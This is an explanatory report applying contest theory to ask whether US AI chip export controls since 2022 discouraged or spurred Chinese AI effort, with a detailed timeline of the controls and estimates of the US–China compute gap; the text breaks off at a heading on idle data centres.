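# Did US chip controls discourage Chinese AI development or spur it on?

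## What would it mean for chip controls to discourage a rival?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chinese AI developers have kept working, but with much less computing power than their American competitors. Some argue that the controls discourage Chinese effort, because a competitor with a large enough handicap sees little point in trying and puts its money elsewhere. Others argue that the controls made chips and AI a national priority in China and drew in money and talent that would otherwise have gone to other fields.

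Economists have studied the general problem for decades, mostly in patents, lobbying and job promotions. They call it a contest, in which competitors use resources to try to win a prize and the losers do not get those resources back. The competitor that is ahead is the leader, which in AI has mostly been the American industry, and the one behind is the laggard, mostly the Chinese industry. Effort is what a competitor chooses to put into the contest, such as money, skilled people, chips or political priority. It differs from results, since a laggard may work harder than ever and still fall further behind, or put in less and keep up because it has found a more efficient method.

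### Compute, AI chips and memory

An AI model such as a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, and instructions for calculating with them. Training sets the weights by passing text or other data through the model, measuring how far off its output is and adjusting the weights slightly, repeatedly for weeks or months. Running the finished model means feeding in a question and calculating an answer, which takes little computing power for one question but a great deal when millions of people ask all day. Training and running a model both consist mostly of multiplication and addition, and the computing power they require is called compute.

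AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend series, do thousands of these sums at the same time, and developers link thousands of chips together in data centres. A processor sits idle if data arrive too slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor, keeps it supplied. Few companies can make HBM, so a country may be able to produce processors and still lack the memory needed for useful AI chips.

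With more compute, a developer can train larger models, try more ideas and serve more customers. Better software, data and engineers can make up for some of a compute shortage. Export controls also rarely cut off compute entirely. A Chinese developer may be able to buy a weaker chip or a domestic one, rent computers abroad or pay a smuggler, but these options tend to make the same amount of computing more expensive. The simplest way to represent chip controls in a contest model is therefore to raise the laggard's cost per unit of input.

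### When the highest input wins

In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins but every bidder pays. *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (Hillman and Riley, 1989) uses such auctions to study political influence and finds that contenders who value the prize less tend to stay out. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) finds all the equilibria, the combinations of plans in which no competitor could gain by changing only its own plan.

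Two rivals compete for a prize worth 100, and each pays 1 per unit of input. Neither can settle on a fixed amount, because the other would put in slightly more and win. In equilibrium, each therefore chooses at random, with every amount from 0 to 100 equally likely. Each spends 50 on average, so together they spend an average of 100, the full value of the prize, and neither can expect a profit.

Suppose the laggard's unit cost now rises to 2. Baye and colleagues point out that a higher unit cost has the same effect as a smaller prize. Only the prize divided by the unit cost matters, and that is 100 for the leader and 50 for the laggard. The laggard will never put in more than 50 units, since 50 units cost it the full 100 that the prize is worth. The leader can therefore guarantee a win by putting in 50 units, and keep the other 50 as profit.

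The laggard's behaviour follows from that guaranteed profit. If G(x) is the probability that the laggard puts in x or less, the leader's expected profit from an input of x is 100·G(x) − x. This must equal 50 for every amount the leader might choose, so G(x) = (50 + x)/100. G(0) is therefore one half, which means the laggard stays out half the time. When it takes part, it chooses an input uniformly between 0 and 50. Its mean input is 12.5, a quarter of what it was, and its mean spending is 25. The leader, whose rival is now often absent, also reduces its mean input, from 50 to 25, and wins three times in four.

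The discouragement effect is the prediction that a competitor with a large enough disadvantage will reduce its effort because that effort is less likely to be worthwhile. A competitor can reach this decision by calculation alone. The effect gets stronger as the handicap grows. At a unit cost of 4, the laggard stays out three-quarters of the time and spends 12.5. Since a country doesn't decide at random whether to build AI, a more natural reading is that many of the projects or companies that would have started never do.

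### When more input only improves the odds

The developer with the most chips does not always build the best model, so a contest that the largest input always wins may overstate the advantage of having more chips. In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed a contest that works like a lottery. Each unit of input is a ticket, so a rival with a third of the tickets has a one-in-three chance of winning. Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives the solution for competitors with different costs.

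With a prize V, inputs x_i and x_j and unit costs c_i and c_j, competitor i wants to maximise V·x_i/(x_i + x_j) − c_i·x_i. It adds input until one more unit brings in just what it costs, which happens when V·x_j/(x_i + x_j)² = c_i. The same condition holds for j with the letters exchanged. Dividing one by the other gives c_i·x_i = c_j·x_j, and putting this back gives

x_i = V·c_j/(c_i + c_j)².

For a prize of 100 and unit costs of 1, each side puts in 25 units. If the laggard's unit cost rises to 2, its input falls to 11.1 units, but its spending falls only from 25 to 22.2.

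The laggard's budget therefore falls by only 11 percent, while its input falls by 56 percent. The leader also spends 22.2. Corchón shows that two rivals who value the prize equally spend the same amount in any contest where only the ratio of their inputs affects the odds. A comparison of American and Chinese budgets would then show no gap, even though the laggard's chance of winning had dropped from a half to a third.

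Baye and colleagues note that the lottery and the auction are versions of the same contest, in which each side's input is raised to some power and its chance of winning is its share of the total. A power of 1 gives the lottery, and as the power grows without limit the contest becomes the auction. How much we should expect chip controls to discourage a rival therefore depends on how decisive a small edge in compute is. Corchón points out that the chance of winning can also stand for a share of the prize, which suits a market where several AI companies divide the customers. Anyone who thinks the first company to reach some level of AI will take everything has reason to use the auction model and to expect a handicapped rival to pull back much further.

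### How being cut off can raise the prize

Both calculations assume that the prize stays at 100, which people who believe in escalation reject. The prize is the difference in value between winning and losing, and they think the controls make losing worse. A failed domestic chip project did China little harm while its companies could buy whatever they liked from Nvidia, but without that supply they would have to go without the chips. A government may also come to see dependence on foreign chips as a danger in itself.

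Suppose that being cut off doubles both the laggard's unit cost, to 2, and its prize, to 200. Its prize divided by its unit cost is then 100 again, the same as the leader's. In the auction, the laggard's mean input returns to 50, and since each unit now costs 2, its spending rises to 100, twice what it was before the controls. The leader's mean input also returns to 50, and its expected profit, which the handicap had raised to 50, falls to zero.

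| Contest | Laggard's situation | Laggard's input | Laggard's spending | Leader's spending | Laggard's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | Equal to the leader | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1/2 |
| Auction | Unit cost 2 | 12.5 | 25 | 25 | 1/4 |
| Auction | Unit cost 2, prize 200 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 1/2 |
| Lottery | Equal to the leader | 25 | 25 | 25 | 1/2 |
| Lottery | Unit cost 2 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 1/3 |
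| Lottery | Unit cost 2, prize 200 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 1/2 |

Escalation is this opposite response, in which the laggard raises its effort because it is behind or has lost access to something. The prize doesn't have to double for the laggard's spending to recover. In the auction, a 41 percent rise in the prize, to about 141, brings its spending back to 50, though its input is then only 25. In the lottery, a 9 percent rise is enough to restore its spending. So over a wide range of cases, a laggard that has been cut off spends more than before and still ends up with less compute. The theory doesn't determine whether the prize rises or by how much, which depends on Chinese companies and Chinese politics.

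### Races in which the laggard drops back

In the auction and the lottery each side chooses once, but AI developers choose again every few months and can see roughly where the others stand. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, starts with a running race in which running hurts, and hurts more at higher speed. A runner who starts far behind may decide that the effort is futile, because they expect the leader to answer any burst of speed with a faster one. The leader can slow down once the other runner gives up.

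Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, modelled this as a race in which two players take turns to move towards a finishing line. The winner often behaves exactly as if the rival did not exist, and competition matters only in the opening stage, if at all. Four things decide whether one player is far enough ahead to make the other give up: how much each values the prize, how patient each is, how efficiently each turns spending into progress, and how far each has to go. A player that values the prize enough can make its rival give up even when the rival is closer to the line. Chip controls make the laggard less efficient and over time may leave it further behind, but the political reaction to them may raise the value it places on winning.

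Vickers also describes joint work with Harris on a race in which one player cares only that the other does not win. This gives that player some strategic advantage. A government that could accept not having the best AI, but could not accept a foreign monopoly on it, would be in a similar position and would be harder to discourage than a company that only wants profit.

Progress is certain in these models, unlike in real research. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers added luck and found a weaker version of the same result, in which the leader makes more effort than the follower and effort rises as the gap narrows. In a later model with a fixed deadline, *To Fight or to Give Up?*, effort is high while the players are level but collapses soon after one of them takes a lead.

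Other economists doubt that this is how research races usually go. In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, Doraszelski (2003) gives the example of the race to sequence the human genome. After Celera Genomics challenged the public Human Genome Project in 1998, the project sped up its work and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. Celera, which had started as the underdog, beat the project by finishing a draft in 2000. Doraszelski also cites several statistical studies in which firms that were behind tried to catch up.

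Doraszelski's own model explains such cases by assuming that firms accumulate knowledge. A firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment depends on both its present research and what it has learned from past research. A firm with a large stock of knowledge can therefore ease off, while a firm with a small stock has to compensate with current effort, so the follower eventually works harder than the leader. If knowledge brings increasing returns, though, the follower may work less than the leader early on. And a firm responds aggressively to a rival's advance only if it already knows a good deal itself; otherwise it gives way. By that logic, controls are less likely to make a country give up if it already has many trained engineers and working AI companies than if it is just starting out.

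*Keep On Fighting* (Clark, Nilssen and Sand, 2014) studies a series of all-pay auctions in which each win gives an advantage in later rounds. At some stage of the series, the laggard's expected effort is always higher than its rival's, even though being at a disadvantage might seem a reason to give up.

Studies of real people do not settle whether falling behind discourages effort. Zizzo tested the 1987 model in a laboratory experiment, also titled *Racing with uncertainty*, and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were moderately behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) reports that weaker contestants perform worse as the difference in ability grows, which is closer to the discouragement effect. However, that study observes performance and assumes that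 effort moves with it. This is reasonable for a tournament but not for chip controls, which can worsen a laggard's results directly while its effort stays the same or rises.

### Four responses and their traces in the data

Besides discouragement and escalation, a laggard can respond by substitution, moving effort from a denied input to another, such as from foreign chips to domestic chips or to software that needs less compute. Suppose foreign compute now costs the laggard 2 per unit, but domestic chips and better software together do the same work for 1.5. In the lottery, its input falls to 16 instead of 11.1, and its spending is 24, almost the original 25. Someone who counted only foreign chips would see a collapse. If the laggard learns from making its own chips, the 1.5 may fall further, eroding a handicap that the leader meant to be permanent.

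A binding constraint stops a competitor from buying as much as it wants, which reduces its inputs without reducing its will to compete. If the laggard in the earlier lottery with unit costs of 1 can buy no more than 10 units at any price, the leader's best response is 21.6 units. Against that, the laggard would like to buy 24.9, almost the same as it chose before the limit. Its spending has dropped by 60 percent, more than in any of the lottery cases above, but it is not discouraged at all. It would pay up to about 2.2 for an eleventh unit, more than twice the normal price.

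| Response | Total spending on AI and chips | Use of the denied input | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discouragement | Falls below what it would have been | Falls, and stays low if supply returns | Cancelled projects, departing staff and investors |
| Escalation | Rises above what it would have been | May fall or recover | New state funds, new entrants, higher political priority |
| Substitution | Roughly steady, with a different make-up | Falls | Growth in domestic chips and in research on efficiency |
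| Binding constraint | Falls or goes unspent | Falls, and jumps if supply returns | Smuggling, high resale prices, rationing, renting abroad |

The best evidence of whether controls have discouraged a rival is whether it buys chips when they become available again. A rival that was held back by a lack of chips will buy at once, while a discouraged one will not bother. Even this can mislead, because a government that wants to replace foreign chips with domestic ones may turn foreign chips away to keep the market for domestic producers.

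Chip controls can also discourage some Chinese organizations while spurring on others. A start-up that cannot get chips may give up on training large models. But a Chinese chipmaker gains customers who used to buy from Nvidia, which gives it more reason to compete, and officials may put public money behind it. A national spending total would hide both the fall in the start-up's spending and the rise in the state's.

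The main difficulty in applying the table is estimating "what it would have been", the laggard's spending without controls. The controls began weeks before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which made AI look far more valuable to almost everyone. Suppose such a boom doubles the prize for both sides, from 100 to 200, at the same time as controls double the laggard's unit cost. In the auction, the laggard then spends 50, the same as before, so the controls seem to have had no effect, but without them it would have spent 100. In the lottery, its spending rises from 25 to 44.4, which looks like escalation, but without the controls it would have reached 50.

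## What did the United States restrict, and when?

The United States first kept China from buying the most advanced machines for making chips, then the chips, then the memory used with them. Since November 2026 it has also restricted the renting of chips in other countries. But it has relaxed the rules several times, so the handicap on Chinese developers has both grown and shrunk.

### Machines first, then chips

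Chip factories print circuits on silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The older deep-ultraviolet machines use 193 nanometres. In 2018 SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, ordered an EUV machine. American officials lobbied the Dutch government, which let ASML's export licence lapse in 2019, and the machine never shipped. Chinese factories could still buy deep-ultraviolet machines, which can make fairly advanced chips by printing a layer in several passes, but this costs more and causes more defects.

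The United States also restricted Huawei, which designs the Ascend AI chips. In 2019 the government barred American companies from supplying Huawei without a licence. In 2020 it extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories make with American tools, and Huawei lost its supplier TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Other Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's best chips.

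On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, began to require a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and said it would normally refuse one. The same rule restricted the tools and American staff that Chinese factories needed to make advanced processors and memory. Chinese companies could still legally buy weaker chips and tools for making older kinds of chip, and could rent computers abroad.

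### How the H800 got under the threshold

BIS uses performance thresholds to decide which chips need a licence. The October 2022 rule covered only chips that reached both of its thresholds. The first was a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The second threshold was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The H100's speed is 900.

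Nvidia made the H800 for Chinese customers. It calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data at only 400 gigabytes per second, which is below the second threshold, so it needed no licence.

Slower links matter because the chips training a large model constantly exchange results. Suppose a training step takes a group of H100s ten seconds, eight for calculating and two for exchanging data. On H800s, the calculating still takes eight seconds but the exchange takes 4.5, so the step is only a quarter longer. Developers can reduce that delay with software that sends less data, as the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek did.

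American officials had expected a much bigger handicap. The Washington think tank CSIS interviewed some of them for its paper *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. They had assumed that Chinese customers would fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and that Nvidia would need years to design a new chip for China. They did not know that Nvidia's chips contain tiny electrical fuses, which the company can blow after manufacture to work around defects. Nvidia used the fuses to slow the links of the A100, the H100's predecessor, and sold the result as the A800. The H800 required only minor re-engineering.

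| Nvidia chip | TPP | Chip-to-chip speed (gigabytes per second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free to sell | Licence needed |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Free to sell | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free to sell | Free to sell |

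Former officials told CSIS that the administration understood the problem by December 2022 but did not act until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China over roughly those twelve months exceeded $9 billion, although that figure includes chips with little use in AI. There was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling during this period because the legal chips were good enough. The ban on top chips therefore added little to the cost of compute in China in its first year.

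### Tighter limits, October 2023 to January 2025

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the test of chip-to-chip speed and required an export licence for any data-centre chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more. BIS also added limits on performance per unit of chip area to stop sellers from getting round the rule by combining many small chips. The new limits were due to take effect in November, but within a week the government told Nvidia to apply them to its main AI chips immediately.

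Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 is just under one of the new thresholds, 2,400. It has fast links but calculates at about 15 percent of the H100's speed. The ten-second training step would take H20s about 55 seconds. The H20 is better suited to running finished models, because a chip producing text spends much of its time reading from memory, and the H20 does this faster than the H100. The 2023 rule therefore made training much more expensive in China but still left a good chip for serving customers.

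Two other changes took effect that November. One required a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to a data centre elsewhere. The other covered more types of chipmaking equipment and extended the licence rules for it to 21 more countries, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Netherlands and Japan had introduced their own equipment limits earlier that year.

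Chinese chipmakers could still buy foreign high-bandwidth memory until late 2024. On 2 December, BIS restricted its export to China, including memory that the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make with American technology. Memory already attached to a legal chip, such as the H20, stayed legal. Chinese companies had been stockpiling memory for months, which delayed the rule's effect on their production. BIS also added 24 types of chipmaking tool to the controls and put 140 more organizations on its restricted list.

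In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control AI chips worldwide. The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The rule sorted countries into tiers, limited how many chips most of them could buy, and for the first time controlled the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so most exporters never had to follow it.

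### Relaxing the rules for the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and sales there stopped almost immediately. In July the government promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. Nvidia sold few H20s to China after that, partly because Beijing discouraged companies from buying them.

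In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. After a trade truce with China, it suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

The largest relaxation concerned the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has more and faster memory. Nvidia had never legally sold such a powerful chip in China. President Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), requires exporters to certify that the United States has enough of the chips, that making them for China will not take factory capacity away from American customers, and that an independent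 American laboratory has tested them. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the total processing performance going to China also may not exceed half of what American customers receive.

Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that exports had been "minimal" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them.

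*Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. Kress had replaced Jensen Huang, who resigned the week before. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, interprets the halt as a sign that Nvidia toughened its stance on China after Huang left. Huang returned on 23 November. By then, Nvidia's board had a new committee on national security and export controls, according to Kok, Yew and Ng's *Jensen Huang is back* (2026).

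Nvidia also had a commercial reason to stop. Around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, so further shipments might only have added to that stock. Nothing in this reporting suggests that Washington withdrew the licences. Nvidia's caution and Beijing's refusal probably both contributed to the drop in sales, but the public evidence doesn't show how much each mattered. The drop does not show that Chinese AI companies had lost interest in the chips.

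### The rule on offshore compute

On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that the November 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies buying advanced chips abroad still applied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But a Malaysian company, for example, could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese one over the internet. A rule restricting such rentals took effect on 19 November 2026.

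According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo. That is about 760 H100s. CSIS reports that the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, so 760 of them would need about five months to repeat it. The limit is therefore high enough for experiments and small services, but too low for training a leading model at a competitive pace.

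BIS adds together the compute of sites that an operator has linked to share resources, so splitting work between them does not avoid the limit. The rule also applies when a data centre switches from other customers to Chinese ones. Renting below the limit remains legal, and larger arrangements are allowed with a licence. Operators that already provide more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. To stop chips from reaching China through other countries, the rule requires licences for sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for American-owned buyers. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Within days, Tencent and Alibaba warned investors of disruption to their AI plans.

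### What Congress was weighing in December 2026

BIS can reverse its own rules, as it did with the H20. By July, Congress was considering putting some of the limits into law by attaching three bills to the annual defence bill, and China had objected (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the bills for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

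*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also address remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, after giving allied governments 150 days to bring in matching controls. None had become law by early December.

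### What officials said they wanted

Three weeks before the October 2022 rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Earlier US policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead. BIS justified the rule by citing the use of such chips in weapons, military planning and surveillance. According to BIS (2026), the 2026 rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the existing restrictions. At a hearing with Huang on 3 December, Scott said of advanced chips going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

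These are aims of denial and delay. The controls can achieve them even if China doubles its spending, as long as it ends up with less compute than it would otherwise have had. A plan to make China give up would fail if China doubled its spending.

The Trump administration also had an aim much closer to discouraging China, but it was directed at chipmakers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers addicted to American technology, while withholding the best ones. Such sales would take customers away from Huawei, so looser controls could discourage Chinese chipmakers while helping Chinese AI developers.

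### Which dates allow a before-and-after comparison

A date is useful for a before-and-after comparison if the controls changed suddenly, the change significantly affected what Chinese companies could buy, and nothing else affected their spending at the same time. No date meets all three conditions. After the October 2022 rule, the H800 soon replaced most of what Chinese companies could no longer buy, and ChatGPT came out eight weeks after the rule. October 2023 is a better date for studying compute, though companies had already stockpiled chips.

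| Date | Change | Value for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | EUV machine blocked | Clear for chipmaking, but the effects took years |
| October 2022 | First rule on AI chips and tools | Good for tools and for the political reaction, poor for compute |
| October 2023 | H800 and A800 blocked | The best date for training compute |
| December 2024 | HBM restricted | Clear in law, but stockpiles delayed the effect |
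| January to May 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule issued and dropped | None, since most of it never applied |
| April 2025 | H20 blocked | Sudden, but the government changed course after three months |
| January 2026 | H200 sales permitted | Weak as a test of demand, because Beijing limited imports |
| November 2026 | Offshore compute restricted | Clear, but very recent and only two days after Nvidia announced its H200 halt |

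## How large is the compute gap, and is it widening?

At the end of 2025, American companies had roughly five times as much AI compute as Chinese companies could use, and the gap has probably widened since. Published estimates of the American advantage range from about fivefold to more than 100-fold, mainly because they measure different things. Some compare the speed of the best chips or the number made in a year. Others count the chips that companies own, or all the compute they can use, including what they rent abroad. Huawei makes few AI chips by American standards, but Chinese developers also use imported, smuggled and rented ones.

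### Performance per chip

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares Nvidia's and Huawei's chips by total processing performance (TPP), using the plans both companies published in 2025. In December 2025, Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, the Ascend 910C. If both companies keep to their plans, the difference will reach 17 times in the second half of 2027. *AI and the American Dream*, Feith's 2026 testimony to a Senate committee, puts the present difference at five to eight times, but the McGuire article it cites gives about five.

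The Ascend chips that Huawei planned for 2026 have a lower TPP than the 910C, while Nvidia's chips keep improving. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the speed of Nvidia's datacenter chips on 16-bit numbers doubles every 1.43 years. At that rate, a fivefold gap would become thirteenfold in two years if Huawei's chips did not improve, so a seventeenfold gap would take somewhat faster progress than usual. Nvidia can achieve some of that progress by putting more silicon into each chip, as in the B300, which contains two processors.

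Specifications also overstate how well Huawei's chips perform. The 910C has about 80 percent of the H100's TPP, but according to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed only 60 percent as well.

Chinese developers can sometimes buy better chips than Huawei's. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that recent changes in American policy could shrink the gap between Nvidia's restricted and unrestricted chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. That 6.7-fold reduction matches the H200's speed advantage over the H20. But most H200s are stuck outside mainland China, so developers there have seen little of the improvement.

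### Chips made in a year

The widest gap is in production. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, converts each company's output into the number of Nvidia B300s with the same total processing performance. By this measure, one B300 equals about five Huawei 910Cs.

IFP estimates Nvidia's 2025 output from its revenue and average prices, and assumes the total stock of Nvidia chips will grow 2.3-fold in 2026. It then divides Nvidia's output by 0.63, the company's share of the TSMC packaging capacity that nearly all American AI chips need. This gives 6.89 million B300-equivalents for all American chip designers in 2026. For Huawei, IFP uses outside forecasts of 62,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis and 160,000 from Bloomberg.

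Dividing 6.89 million by these figures shows that American companies would make between 43 and 111 times as much compute as Huawei. IFP assumes that other Chinese chipmakers together make half as much compute as Huawei, which brings its central estimate for China to 167,000 and the American advantage to 41 times.

The Huawei forecasts date from 2025, but later reports of the company's plans fit them. KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026* (2025) gives a target of 600,000 910Cs, or about 120,000 B300-equivalents. Tom's Hardware reports a target of roughly 750,000 Ascend 950PRs for 2026. Since the 950PR has a lower TPP than the 910C, that would be fewer than 150,000 B300-equivalents.

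McGuire compares Huawei with Nvidia alone. In a scenario generous to Huawei, it makes 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, far more than public estimates suggest. Its output still falls from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 4 percent and then 2 percent. Under McGuire's more moderate assumptions, the figure is under 3 percent in 2026 and 1 percent in 2027. Shortages of memory and of advanced chipmaking tools limit how fast Huawei can expand.

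IFP also estimates how much compute each country's developers would gain in a year, which these ratios do not measure. It calculates that American companies would acquire 31 times as much as Chinese ones in 2026 if they bought three-quarters of the American-designed chips and China got none. If smugglers took 4 percent of those chips to China, the advantage would fall to about 11 times, because American production is so large that even a small smuggled share can exceed Huawei's entire output.

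### Chips that Chinese companies own

*AI Chip Owners*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates who owns the AI chips already sold, based on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, which are each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned more than 70 percent. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, which implies that Chinese companies had about 1 million.

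That 5 percent leaves out smuggled chips and computers rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, which implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents, or 10 percent of the world total.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds up each source of supply:

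| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Remote access abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Without remote access, ChinaTalk's total is about 1.8 million, close to Epoch AI's. But ChinaTalk takes its figures for Nvidia and Huawei from Epoch AI, so the agreement does less to confirm either total. The smuggling estimate is especially uncertain. News of one alleged plot involving executives of the server maker Super Micro raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

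More recent estimates of smuggling are higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, SemiAnalysis, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, and a data centre needs about twice as much power as its chips. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole data centres, it is enough for about 1.1 million H100s.

Converting chips to H100-equivalents also hides differences in what they are good for. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which are well suited to running finished models, but ChinaTalk counts them as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. It counts each 910C as 0.77 of an H100, which is too high if DeepSeek's figure of 60 percent is right.

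### Compute that Chinese companies can use from anywhere

Chinese companies also rent compute in other countries, often in Southeast Asia. Public records contain little about these arrangements. ChinaTalk starts from known projects and adds an allowance for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, with the low end more likely.

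ChinaTalk's central estimate is that offshore compute makes up 36 percent of the Chinese total. Kok and colleagues report that Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates roughly 30 percent. IFP's October 2026 estimate is 24 percent, with another 22 percent from smuggled chips, according to the Korean news report *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (정, 2026). Offshore compute is probably between a quarter and a third of what Chinese developers use.

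A data centre's distance from China should matter little when training large models, because the chips in a training run exchange most of their data inside one data centre. ChinaTalk, however, doubts that Chinese companies can train large models in data centres abroad, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. Tencent warned in November that losing access to advanced compute could slow work on its next Hunyuan model.

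| Measure | United States | China | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best chip, end of 2025 (McGuire) | Nvidia's B300 generation | Huawei's 910C | about 5 times |
| Chips made in 2026, in B300-equivalents (IFP) | 6.89 million | about 167,000 | about 41 times |
| Chips owned, end of 2025, in H100-equivalents (Epoch AI) | over 14 million | about 2 million | about 7 times |
| Usable compute, around the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents (ChinaTalk) | over 14 million | about 2.8 million | about 5 times |

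The 14 million figure covers only the five largest American owners, so it leaves out companies such as xAI. It also includes some compute that the five rent to foreign customers.

### Reports of idle data centres

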